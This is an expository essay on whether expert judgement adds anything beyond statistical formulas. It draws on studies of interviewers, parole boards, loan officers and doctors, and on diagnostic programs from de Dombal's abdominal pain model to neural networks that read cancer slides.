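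Researchers who have looked for useful judgement beyond what a formula captures have generally found little. Dawes and colleagues say studies consistently find that the only part of a judgement related to accuracy is the part a weighted sum of the features can reproduce. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, reports pooled results that also favoured rules over judgement, and describes the insight beyond the formula as typically zero or very small. Kuncel and colleagues allow that judges may have real insights but apply them too unreliably for them to show.

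Karelaia and Hogarth's average of .13 for judges who assess the evidence themselves, as interviewers do, was slightly more encouraging. A short calculation converts such a residual correlation into a gain in accuracy:

new squared validity = old squared validity + (1 − old squared validity) × (residual correlation)²

If a formula has a validity of .50, a residual correlation of .13 raises the validity only to .51, and a residual correlation of .30 would raise it to .56. So even if an interviewer really can see things that the form omits, an employer who adds the interviewer's overall rating to the formula may notice almost no difference in the people it hires.

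### What counts as a part

Einhorn published a second paper in 1974, *Cue Definition and Residual Judgment*. Its title combines two problems that researchers often treat separately, but what counts as residual judgement depends on how the named features are defined.

For example, if a pathologist notices that fibrous tissue lies in orderly bands but the form has only one space for fibrous tissue, the observation can go only into the global rating, where it looks like intuition or error. Separate spaces for orderly and disorderly tissue would let the pathologist record it as a named feature.

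If an interview form has a single score for "sociability", a candidate who gets on with everyone and one who talks a great deal and listens to nobody might both receive a 4, even though the interviewer may see the difference. If adding the overall rating then improves the formula's predictions, the employer should ask interviewers what they are responding to and try to add it to the form. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* notes that rating the specific tasks in a job generally leads to better judgements than rating the job as a whole, though researchers still dispute how far to break judgements down.

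Poor weights can also make residual judgement look more valuable than it is. If an employer simply averages the trait scores, but one trait matters much more than the others, an interviewer who knows this will give overall ratings that predict better than the average, even without observing anything more. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the ratings with a formula whose weights come from outcomes. The flat maximum suggests that better weights alone would seldom produce a large gain, but the gains from overall ratings are also small, so better weights could still explain them.

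### Kahneman's army interview

The best-known evidence in favour of an overall impression comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), in 1955, as a 21-year-old lieutenant in the Israeli army, he had to set up a new interview for all recruits to predict who would do well in the infantry, the artillery, the tank corps and other branches. Until then, interviewers had chatted with each recruit for about 15 minutes and then made up their minds. When the army compared their conclusions with the recruits' performance some months later, it found that the interviews had predicted performance badly.

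Kahneman replaced the chat with a fixed set of questions about the recruit's civilian life. According to a passage from his Nobel autobiography, quoted by albertcory50 in *My Intellectual Heroes Part 3*, interviewers used the answers to rate six aspects of personality, including "masculine pride" and "sense of obligation". Another was punctuality. UBS's *Daniel Kahneman* reports that interviewers were told to ask detailed questions about particular topics and not to worry about their general impression.

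The interviewers hated this procedure. Kahneman recalls in Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow* that one told him, "You are turning us into robots." They nearly mutinied, so he offered a compromise. The interviewers would ask the set questions and complete the six ratings, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

When performance data arrived a few months later, the new interview predicted much better than the old one, as Kahneman had expected. He told Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that he was surprised that the final intuitive judgement predicted performance as well as the average of the six ratings, and added something the ratings had missed.

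Kahneman's second observation follows almost automatically from the first. If two predictions are equally valid but not identical, their average predicts better than either one. For example, if each has a validity of .30, their average has a validity of .32 when they correlate .80 and .34 when they correlate .60. The closed-eyes rating would have added nothing only if it had matched the average of the six ratings exactly. It is more surprising that the closed-eyes rating was as valid as that average, since the pathologists' ratings, and the interviewers' global judgements in Ganzach's database, were less valid than a formula.

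The army story is limited evidence. Kahneman described the result some 60 years later, from memory and without figures. The new interview also differed from the old one in several ways, including the questions, the ratings and the use of an average, so comparing the two does not show which change helped. The average gave all six traits the same weight, so the interviewers' overall impressions may partly have corrected the weights.

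Still, the account agrees with the Ganzach study on the main point, that an overall rating can add something to the trait scores from a structured interview. The army evidently thought the interview worth its considerable cost. In 1982, when Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar looked for a cheaper alternative in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, an interviewer was still seeing every enlisted man individually to measure the personality factors.

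### The parole interviewers

A study of parole in Pennsylvania is much less favourable to interviewers. It includes a version of the residual judgement test and some evidence about why the interviewers' ratings failed.

Carroll, Wiener and colleagues collected questionnaires on 1,035 hearings held in 1977 and 1978 for *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (1982). The interviewers were the five members of the parole board. They typically read a prisoner's file for five to ten minutes, interviewed the prisoner, and then filled in a two-page form with more than 70 items. Some items were facts, such as age and number of convictions. Others were specific judgements, such as how well the prisoner had behaved in prison, and a few were broad predictions, such as the risk of future crime.

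The often-quoted figure of 743 is the number of cases in which the files recorded a final decision to grant or refuse parole. The test of accuracy used a different group, the 838 people whom the board released in Pennsylvania and followed for a year. Carroll and colleagues compared seven judgements about them with four outcomes: failure on parole, a new conviction, a technical violation (such as not reporting to the parole officer) and absconding. The judgements included the interviewers' four predictive ratings, their initial decision, and the recommendations of the prison staff and of the analyst who had summarised the case. None correlated above .06 with any outcome.

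The study could not follow up prisoners who stayed in prison, but this explains less of the weak correlation between interviewers' ratings and parole outcomes than the board's near-total agreement with its interviewers suggests. Most prisoners refused parole at their first hearing got it at a later one, and only 42 of the 946 people tracked were still without it when the study ended. The follow-up lost 34 per cent of the prisoners with a poor or very poor prognosis, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. That would have lowered the correlations for the interviewers' ratings somewhat, but probably lowered those for offence type and previous convictions less, since the missing prisoners did not differ significantly on either. Two-thirds of the prisoners with a poor or very poor prognosis were still in the sample, and they did hardly any worse on parole than the others.

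The formula built on three background facts reached .22, but its weights came from the same parolees whose failures it predicted. Correcting for chance lowers the figure only to about .21, because there were nearly 700 cases and only three facts. But the board's research staff had chosen these facts from a longer list because they predicted the outcome, which the correction does not allow for. The US Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score, a nine-item scale that uses similar facts, provides better evidence. It correlated about .3 with success on parole, both in the cases used to build it and in new ones.

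Even the three-fact formula, with its correlation of .22, did not help in deciding whom to release. About three-quarters of the parolees succeeded, so predicting success for everyone was right about three times in four. The formula made no more correct predictions than that. It ranked parolees roughly by risk but could not pick out a group more likely to fail than to succeed.

### A useful part of a useless verdict

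Carroll and colleagues then looked for the best predictors of each specific outcome among all the facts and judgements they had collected, including the interviewers' ratings. None of the interviewers' broad predictions was among them. For new convictions, the resulting formula had a correlation of .18 and used the parolee's age, the type of the original offence, and the interviewer's rating of whether the parolee had an alcohol problem.

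The alcohol rating is the closest thing in the parole study to the pathologists' scores. The interviewer's judgment of this one aspect of a prisoner's life helped to predict new crimes, but the same interviewer's rating of the risk of future crime did not. The evidence is weak, because the researchers searched well over a hundred variables and some were bound to look useful by chance. But other studies had also found that alcohol problems predicted failure on parole.

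Only one of the interviewers' broader judgements succeeded. Their ratings of assaultive potential correlated .27 with the seriousness of new crimes, but the sample was only 88 parolees, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about .06 to .45. Once past heroin use was in the formula, no other variable, including the assaultiveness rating, improved the prediction enough to be included. The interviewers had probably noticed something real about these parolees. They seem to have based the rating largely on records of past assaults and weapons offences, which was sensible.

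The interviewers' broader predictions may have gone wrong because they relied too much on behaviour in prison. Prisoners who broke the rules tended to get a poor prognosis. These prisoners committed more technical violations on parole, but they were no more likely to be convicted of new crimes. If this explanation is right, the interviewers erred more by giving a large weight to a fact with little relation to crime than by failing to keep many facts in mind.

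Carroll and colleagues offer another possibility. The interviewers filled in the form after reaching their decision, so an interviewer who had already decided to refuse parole because of bad conduct may have marked the prisoner as a poor risk to make the form consistent. Among prisoners who were granted parole, where there was no refusal to justify, conduct and prognosis were still correlated, but only at .25. We can't tell from the data whether the interviewers inferred the risk from the conduct or adjusted the risk rating to fit the decision.

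### Parts first, whole last

Kahneman concluded from the army interview that "intuition is okay, but you don't want to have it too early." None of these studies tested this advice directly by having some interviewers give the overall rating first and others last. The case for it is partly that an early verdict can influence the separate scores.

An interviewer who takes to a recruit in the first minute may go on to score the recruit as punctual, dutiful and proud, whatever the answers were. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The formula for the validity of a plain sum, given in the section on graduate admissions, shows how it can make the combined score less valid. Six trait scores with validities of .20 each, and correlations of .20 with one another, have a combined validity of .35. If a halo raises those correlations to .80 without changing the separate validities, the combined validity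 falls to .22, barely more than that of a single score.

Scoring the parts first protects those scores from the overall impression, but it does not guarantee that the overall rating will be accurate. Einhorn's pathologists also scored nine features before rating the severity of the disease, and their severity ratings were still almost unrelated to survival. The army interviewers had two advantages over them. They judged how good a soldier the recruit would be, which was close to what the army measured later, and they rated traits chosen with that outcome in mind. Either difference might explain why their overall ratings did better, and so might the fact that recruits' performance is easier to predict than the survival of patients with Hodgkin's disease.

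The evidence is clearer that the overall rating, once made, should go into the formula as a number, and that the interviewer should not use it to overrule the result. Goldberg's judges gained nothing over the MMPI rule when they were free to depart from it, and Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment about baseball. People had to pick the winner of an annual award from several candidates, and learned that the player whose team finished highest had won 70 per cent of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who did not, apparently because they followed this rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

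Adding the rating to the formula with a modest weight limits the damage a bad impression can do. Meijer and colleagues say that adding it generally makes decisions neither better nor worse unless the rating gets a high weight, and that it gives interviewers more sense of control. Ganzach's results and Kahneman's story suggest a larger benefit, but the rating may still be worth adding if it doesn't make decisions worse and keeps interviewers willing to fill in the form properly.

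Their tutorial includes an invented example of five candidates for a management job, each with four scores out of 5 and an overall impression on the same scale. The strongest candidate has a total of 17 on the four scores, the next has 15, and a third has 13, but the interviewer's impressions rank these three in reverse order, at 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Adding the impression as a fifth score of equal weight gives totals of 19.5, 18 and 16.5, so the order stays the same. If the impression counted as much as the four scores together, all three would tie on 27.

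## Where experts matched or beat the formula

An employer who puts an interviewer's overall rating into a formula assumes that the formula will weigh the rating against the other scores better than the interviewer would. A few studies seem to contradict that assumption. In 1986, Meehl looked back over about 90 comparisons of experts with formulas, and hardly half a dozen favoured the expert, even slightly. In 1993, Dawes and colleagues put the number of comparisons at nearly 140 and noted that the exceptions came mainly from medicine.

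An expert can beat a formula by combining the same facts better or by knowing useful facts that the formula lacks. Only better combining would contradict what Dawes concluded from Einhorn's study of pathologists. Extra knowledge would suggest that the form used to record the experts' observations left out useful information.

### Loan officers and failing firms

In 1976 the accounting researcher Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers had requested these ratios themselves. Sixteen of them worked for small banks in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, and 27 for large banks in Philadelphia.

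On average the officers classified 44.4 of the 60 firms correctly (74 per cent), while the models Libby fitted to each officer's answers averaged 43.3 (72 per cent). The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77 per cent of the officers did better than their own models. In 1979 Dawes knew of no other published case in which models of judges had failed to outperform the judges themselves. This was possibly because the officers were highly skilled and bankruptcy is an unusually clear-cut outcome.

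Goldberg found another explanation in the ratios themselves. Many had highly skewed distributions, with most firms close together and a few far away. Suppose five firms have assets worth 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 16 times their debts. A weighted sum treats the step from 4 to 16 as 24 times as large as the step from 0.5 to 1. A loan officer probably thinks the first step is the one that matters, since the firm at 0.5 owes twice what it owns and the top two firms both look safe. No single weight can reproduce that judgment well. If we count doublings instead, the first step is one unit and the last is two, so a weighted sum can match the officer's judgments much more closely. When Goldberg rescaled the skewed ratios and refitted the models, the result reversed, and 72 per cent of the models did better than their officers.

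The first set of models lacked a sensible scale for each of the five ratios, while the officers evidently had one. Choosing the scale is part of coding, the part of the task where Dawes thought experts were skilled. Libby's original finding therefore doesn't show that the officers were especially good at combining the ratios. Extra knowledge can't explain the finding either, because the officers and their models had the same ratios.

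Formulas fitted to outcomes did better than the officers and their models. Dawes and colleagues reported 82 per cent accuracy for two earlier statistical models, by William Beaver and Edward Deacon, though Dawes had earlier given about 78 per cent for the same work when tested on new cases. Dawes also reported that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, sorted 48 of Libby's 60 firms correctly, or 80 per cent. Of the 43 officers, nine beat the ratio, three tied with it and 31 did worse. Choosing a ratio after the bankruptcies are known may slightly overstate its accuracy, and half the firms in the sample failed, which is unlike what loan officers see at work.

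### Acute abdominal pain

The evidence on abdominal pain is less favourable to formulas, because a program that outperformed senior doctors in one hospital did worse than ordinary doctors in others. In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds followed 304 patients whose abdominal pain had begun within the week before they arrived. Of these patients, 28 per cent had appendicitis and 49 per cent had "non-specific" pain, for which the hospital found no cause that needed surgery. A registrar, a doctor in specialist training, questioned and examined each patient, and the researchers entered the registrar's findings into a computer.

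The program used Bayes's rule, a method of revising probabilities in light of evidence. For each of seven conditions, it multiplied the share of past patients who had the condition by how often patients with that condition had shown each finding. The table shows the calculation for two findings and two conditions. The share of patients with each condition comes from the Leeds patients, and the other percentages are invented.

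| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 28% | 49% |
| Of these, tender low on the right side | 80% | 30% |
| Of these, pain has moved since it began | 60% | 15% |
| Product | 13.4% | 2.2% |

If these were the only two possibilities, the probability that a patient with both findings had appendicitis would be 13.4/(13.4 + 2.2), or 86 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the program in effect computed another weighted sum, with weights taken from the records of past patients.

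The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8 per cent of the patients, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each one. It was right in 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors were right in 75. The doctors also diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain proved to be non-specific, compared with six for the program. The doctors had more information than the program used, because they had met the patients and often saw them some hours after the registrar had, when the signs had become clearer. They still did worse, so on this occasion the formula must have combined the findings better.

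Later results, however, favoured the doctors. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program of this type and an amended version on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the hospital, and the amended version in 56 to 62 per cent. The doctors were right in 65 per cent. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

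The reversal happened because the programs' accuracy had fallen by 30 percentage points or more, while the doctors' accuracy had barely changed. Senior and junior doctors at Leeds together were right in 66 per cent of their diagnoses, almost the same as in Scotland. Part of the programs' fall was already visible in a trial at eight British centres, in which de Dombal took part. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), the report of that trial, found the computer's first choice correct in 68.2 per cent of 5,739 cases, leaving out patients whose diagnosis the doctor had thought too obvious to enter.

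### Why the program travelled badly

One reason is that hospitals receive different patients. Hasman points out in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that referral policy changes how common each condition is on the ward, and the program's calculation starts from those frequencies. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) report in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* that 15 per cent of the patients in Sutton's study had appendicitis, about half the share at Leeds. If we change appendicitis to 15 per cent in the table and raise non-specific pain to 62 per cent, the same two findings give a 72 per cent probability of appendicitis. A program still using the Leeds frequencies would give 86 per cent.

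Another reason is the coding of the findings. Before building the program, de Dombal's team checked which findings different doctors recorded the same way, dropped those the doctors disagreed on, and defined the rest precisely. Hasman reports that doctors at other hospitals understood some of the terms differently and needed training before the program worked well.

Liu and colleagues compared many diagnostic tools for abdominal pain by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. The ratio was 8.2 times as high for tools tested where they were developed as for tools tested elsewhere, which is roughly the difference between classifying 90 per cent of both groups correctly and classifying 76 per cent correctly. Tools also did better when their developers ran the test.

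The weights had to come from patients' records. When De Dombal's group replaced the recorded frequencies with doctors' own estimates of how often each finding goes with each disease, which would have saved a great deal of survey work, the program became significantly less accurate. The doctors could recognise the findings well enough to support a good formula in Leeds, but they could not weight them accurately. Dawes claimed something similar about the pathologists, but De Dombal's group tested the weights directly.

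The trial by Adams and colleagues also separated the program's effect from that of the form that supplied its data. Before the trial, the first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in about 46 per cent of cases. Doctors who received only the structured form reached 57 per cent, and those who also used the computer reached 65. Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, published the same year as the Scottish study, likewise attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some of it to feedback. Because the baseline came from an earlier period, other changes in the hospitals may have contributed, and some of the improvement came from doctors who had previously recorded no diagnosis at all. Still, naming the features seems to have improved these doctors' unaided judgement, which it did not do for Einhorn's pathologists.

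The Scottish doctors had more information than the program, because they had the patient in front of them and the program had only coded answers and a table of frequencies. Without a test in which doctors see only the coded answers, we can't tell whether they also combined the findings better. The two methods may also make different mistakes. In 13 studies that Liu and colleagues pooled, the tools raised about 38 per cent fewer false alarms than unaided doctors but may have missed about a third more real cases, though the difference in missed cases could be due to chance.

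### The bedside and the sales office

Dawes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which a critical care specialist made more accurate predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system that indicates how likely an intensive care patient is to die. APACHE-II assigns points for measurements such as blood pressure, along with age and chronic illness. The specialist had taken the patient's history, done a physical examination, and looked at the laboratory results and X-rays. Two years later, another group reported that a new version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did.

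The specialist's additional information is enough to explain the first result, so that result gives no reason to think the specialist was better at combining information. The second result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a formula that beats one group of doctors may still do worse than another group. Predictions of death in intensive care are also harder to compare, because doctors who expect a patient to die may stop treatment, making death more likely. This would inflate the doctors' accuracy relative to that of a formula nobody acts on.

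Managers who forecast sales offer the best case for keeping the expert. In 1990 the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared managers' forecasts with those of statistical models and recommended averaging the two, or "50% model and 50% manager". They included the managers' forecasts because the managers "clearly had more information available to them than did the models", and they called this information intuition. A manager might know that a competitor was about to close.

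The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one, as the army interviewers' ratings showed, but only if the weaker forecast is accurate enough and different enough from the stronger. The formula for the validity of a plain sum, given in the section on graduate admissions, also applies to an average. If a model has a validity of .50, a manager has one of .40 and their forecasts correlate .50, the average has a validity of .52, slightly better than the model alone. If the forecasts correlate .80, the average has a validity of only .47, and the company would do better to use the model alone. The same arithmetic may explain why nobody recommends an equal average for the MMPI profiles. Goldberg's rule had a validity of .44 and the average psychologist .28, so averaging would help only if the two correlated less than about .34, which is unlikely because both use the same 11 scores.

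Dawes and colleagues would rather find out what the manager knows and add it to the model. When others urged people to combine their judgment with their models, Dawes and colleagues replied that people should use their judgment to improve the models. This works for information that comes up repeatedly, but a competitor's closure may happen once in ten years, and a single case isn't enough to estimate how much weight it should get in the model.

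### The broken leg

In Meehl's well-known example, a sociologist has an equation that uses facts such as age and academic subject to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema this evening, and it gives a probability of 90 per cent. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the sample.

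Meehl thought the broken-leg example justified few departures from a formula. We can safely override the equation in that case because a broken leg is easy to verify and everyone knows how such an injury affects people's plans. Most of the special circumstances that lead experts to depart from a formula have neither property. An expert who thinks that an applicant's poor grades don't count, or that a patient's manner is reassuring, has no comparable reason for confidence.

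When there are only two possible answers, overriding a formula means choosing the other one, so it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. Suppose a formula is right about 900 patients in 1,000. A doctor spots all ten real broken legs among the formula's errors and corrects them. The doctor also overrides the formula for 40 patients who seem just as exceptional but are not, and the formula was right about 36 of them. Altogether the doctor has corrected 14 errors and made 36 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to about 88 per cent.

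People are likely to see too many broken-leg exceptions because such cases are memorable. Dawes describes a psychologist who once knew somebody with an IQ of "only" 130 who earned an advanced degree. He suggests that clinicians keep written records of their predictions so that they remember their failures as easily as their successes. An organisation could do the same with overrides by logging each one with its reason and later checking how often they were right.

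The experimental evidence against letting experts override a formula freely is consistent but limited. It comes mostly from the studies already described, in which judges who saw the answer from Goldberg's rule or a rule about baseball awards did no better than the rule, or did worse. Dawes and colleagues call the number of settings unfortunately small. Neither task offered much scope for a real broken-leg case. The judges of MMPI profiles, for example, had no patient to look at.

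### Testing for knowledge outside the form

The test for residual judgement, which adds an expert's rating to a formula, can mislead if the formula is poor. With Libby's unscaled ratios, for example, an officer's answers might have improved the formula without containing any extra information.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), the computer scientist Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a way to test whether an expert can distinguish cases with the same recorded features, without relying on any particular formula. The researcher pairs patients whose recorded features are identical, or nearly so, and measures how well the expert's predictions match the outcomes. Then, for each pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two predictions, and measures the match again. Repeating this many times shows how well the predictions would match if the expert had used only the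 recorded features. If the real predictions do better than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert must have been using other information.

For example, a doctor might see ten pairs of patients with matching forms and, in each pair, admit one patient to hospital and send the other home. If only one patient in each pair turns out to need hospital care, a doctor who knows nothing beyond the form has an even chance of admitting the right one each time. That doctor would get at least nine of the ten right by luck about once in 100 tries, so such a result would be good evidence of extra knowledge. The same doctor would get at least seven right by luck about one time in six.

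Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who were deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard screening score did not use, even though the score was arguably more accurate. Ganzach's interviewers likewise predicted less well than a rule but still improved its predictions. The test doesn't identify the extra information. It also requires pairs of closely matched patients, because otherwise the doctor may be responding to a small recorded difference between the two.

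In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah looked for the cases in which human judgement helps. In one X-ray classification task, these made up nearly 30 per cent of patients, and their method could identify them in advance. This suggests that organisations could make overriding more disciplined by using evidence to settle beforehand which kinds of case the expert may decide.

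### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as commanders of fire crews. In 2009 they tried to establish where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treats intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to say how.

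Such recognition can be accurate only if some cues reliably go with the outcome and the expert has been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. There are usually signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but hardly any of where a share price will go next, because other traders have already acted on whatever is publicly known. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One physician in the early 20th century seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

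Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because it depends more on whether the evidence fits together than on how good the evidence is. Experts may also be skilled in one part of their job and have little skill in another. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. Similarly, a pathologist could be excellent at recognising a Reed-Sternberg cell, which colleagues can confirm the same day, but have no skill in predicting survival.

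These conditions fit the contrary cases fairly well. A surgeon who operates for appendicitis learns within hours whether the diagnosis was right, though a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out. Loan officers wait years to learn which firms fail. Kahneman and Klein say that studies of clinicians have not produced a clear example of experts missing a highly reliable cue that a formula uses. The loan officers' case comes close, because they made little use of the ratio of assets to liabilities, perhaps because their feedback was slow. Feedback alone is not enough. Judges who practised on thousands of MMPI profiles, with the answers supplied, never became as accurate as Goldberg's rule, presumably because the cues were too weak for anyone to learn by eye.

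Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to clearly outperform people when cues are weak or when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable. A formula can detect weak cues in a large set of records and apply them consistently. When outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, people fail through occasional lapses of attention, which automated systems such as airport trains don't have. A formula also has requirements, including a sound list of features, a reliable measure of the outcome, plenty of similar cases, and stable conditions. The abdominal pain program met these requirements in Leeds, but at least the last was no longer met when the program was used elsewhere.

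Klein's colleagues found a way to use intuition without choosing between expert and formula. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers asked them what they had noticed at each point in particular incidents and drew up a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the list became a training programme for new staff.

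## When software names or scores the features

The neonatal nurses had noticed signs of infection that were missing from the medical literature. This fits Dawes's view that people must decide what to look for, even if a formula combines the observations better. Programs that read tissue slides test that view. Since the 1980s, researchers have given software more of the pathologist's work, first combining the observations and later also scoring and choosing the features.

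### Pathfinder

Pathfinder combined the evidence but left pathologists to identify the features. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983 to help general pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, including Hodgkin's disease. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, specialists had to change as many as 65 per cent of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) wrote that pathologists may make such errors because they miss or misread a feature, or because they combine the evidence badly. The researchers worked mainly on the second problem, since a pathologist has to weigh more than 100 features against more than 60 diseases.

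The pathologist entered a few features from the slide, and the program listed the possible diseases with their probabilities and suggested what to check next. In one demonstration, the user reported that follicles (round clusters of immune cells) filled more than 90 per cent of the node and lay back to back. After the user entered one more detail about the follicles, the program suggested looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The user reported that these were prominent, which left only one diagnosis, the early phase of AIDS.

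De Dombal's program for abdominal pain took its probabilities from patients' records. For Pathfinder, one expert, Bharat Nathwani, estimated nearly 14,000 probabilities, because collecting enough cases to measure them would have taken too long and cost too much. This was risky, because de Dombal's program had become less accurate when doctors' estimates replaced recorded frequencies. Some of Nathwani's estimates were also wrong. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of histiocytes never occur in most diseases, then saw small numbers of them in unexpected places while testing an early version. After watching for them in daily work for a year, Nathwani gave new estimates.

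*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program. The simpler version treated the features as unrelated to one another once the disease is known, while the later one allowed for links between them. For example, in some diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the channels between the follicles have been destroyed. A community pathologist entered the features of 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani because they were difficult. Nathwani then read only the list of features for each case and judged how probable each disease was. The later version recommended the diagnosis that followed from Nathwani's probabilities in 50 cases, and the simpler version did so in 47.

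Pathfinder's score of 50 out of 53 is impressive, but the standard was an expert combining a list of features mentally. The evaluation therefore assumed that experts do this well, which is what Einhorn had tested. Pathfinder could match Nathwani but could not do better, as Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledged. The result also concerns only diagnosis, and a program that names the disease correctly may still be little help in predicting how long a patient will live.

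Heckerman and Nathwani had considered using the patient's true disease as the standard, but rejected it because of how pathologists report features. In their experience, an expert usually recognises the disease at once and, when asked for features, reports mostly those that confirm the diagnosis. Pathologists who do not specialise in lymph nodes miss or misread some features, and these errors were large enough to hide the difference between the two versions. An organisation that wants feature scores may therefore have to choose between a specialist whose scores favour their initial diagnosis and a generalist who makes more mistakes.

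The evaluation also produced some evidence that, even when an expert supplies the numbers for a formula, it helps to ask for smaller judgements and let the formula combine them. Nathwani rated the later version clearly higher in 12 cases, and in eight of these the links between features helped. But in five of the eight, the community pathologist had not reported any linked features. In those five, the later version did better because Nathwani's estimates had improved. For the simpler version, Nathwani had directly estimated the colour of the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) of large cells in each disease. For the later one, Nathwani estimated which kinds of large cell occur in each disease, then the colour for each kind, and the program did the averaging.

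### Software that measures the slide

Pathologists who grade breast cancer combine their observations by rule. They score three features from 1 to 3: how far the tumour cells still form tubes, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. They add the scores, and a total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. The three features date back to a 1928 study. The grade is an equally weighted sum of these features, so a program that predicts survival better must have better features, scores or weights.

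Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, built a program called C-Path that measured 6,642 features of each image. The researchers still did part of the naming. They decided what kinds of thing the program should measure, such as the size, shape and texture of objects and the distances between them, and they marked small regions in 158 images as either epithelium (the tissue that the tumour cells form) or stroma (the supporting tissue around it). The program learned from these examples to tell the two apart and took its measurements in each. A regression then chose and weighted the features that best predicted which of 248 Dutch patients would be alive after five years.

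Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per feature would require at least about 100,000 patients for 6,642 features. Beck and colleagues used a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This greatly reduces overfitting but cannot rule it out, so the important results come from patients not used to fit the regression. C-Path's predictions were strongly related to survival among held-out Dutch patients and among 286 patients in Vancouver. A pathologist's grades of the same Dutch images, made by the standard rules, were not significantly related to survival.

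That comparison put the pathologist at a disadvantage. Each image showed a sample of tissue only 0.6 millimetres across, whereas pathologists normally grade whole slides. The Vancouver grades came from whole slides and still did not predict survival significantly, but many different community pathologists had assigned them, probably by varying standards. The regression also had the usual advantage of being fitted to the outcomes of past patients.

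Like the program for abdominal pain, C-Path had trouble in a new hospital. People had marked regions on both Dutch and Vancouver slides to train it. When Beck and colleagues repeated the work with only the Dutch markings, the predictions for Vancouver were no longer statistically significant. The program needed people to mark examples of stroma on slides from each laboratory.

C-Path showed that the standard list of features was incomplete. Eleven of the model's features had weights reliably different from zero, and three of these described the stroma, which is not part of the standard grade. Pathologists had graded breast cancer for some 80 years without scoring stromal features, yet these were more strongly related to survival than the epithelial ones.

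### Tumour cells next to fat

C-Path could select only from measurements that people had thought of. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, removed that limit by training a neural network without specifying which features of the tissue mattered. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. They trained theirs on slides from 2,439 patients with bowel cancer of intermediate stage, using 16 small patches per patient picked at random from the area around the tumour. Training adjusted the weights step by step so that patients who died of the cancer sooner got higher risk scores.

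In two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients, the network's scores had AUCs of .70 and .69. The AUC is the chance that a patient who dies of the cancer within five years has a higher score than one who does not, so guessing gives .50 and perfect prediction gives 1. Nine standard facts, including age, tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, predicted survival about as well, with an AUC of .68 in both groups. Adding the network's scores to these facts raised the AUC to .73 and .72.

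A risk score from a neural network is a global rating, and nobody can read the reasons for it from the weights. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore modelled the network's scores, much as Goldberg had modelled the clinical psychologists' judgments. They used another network to sort the patches into 200 groups of similar-looking patches, measured how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group, and fitted a regression that predicted the risk scores from these measurements. The 200 groups accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the scores in one set of patients and 80 per cent in the other, while the nine standard facts accounted for only 18 per cent.

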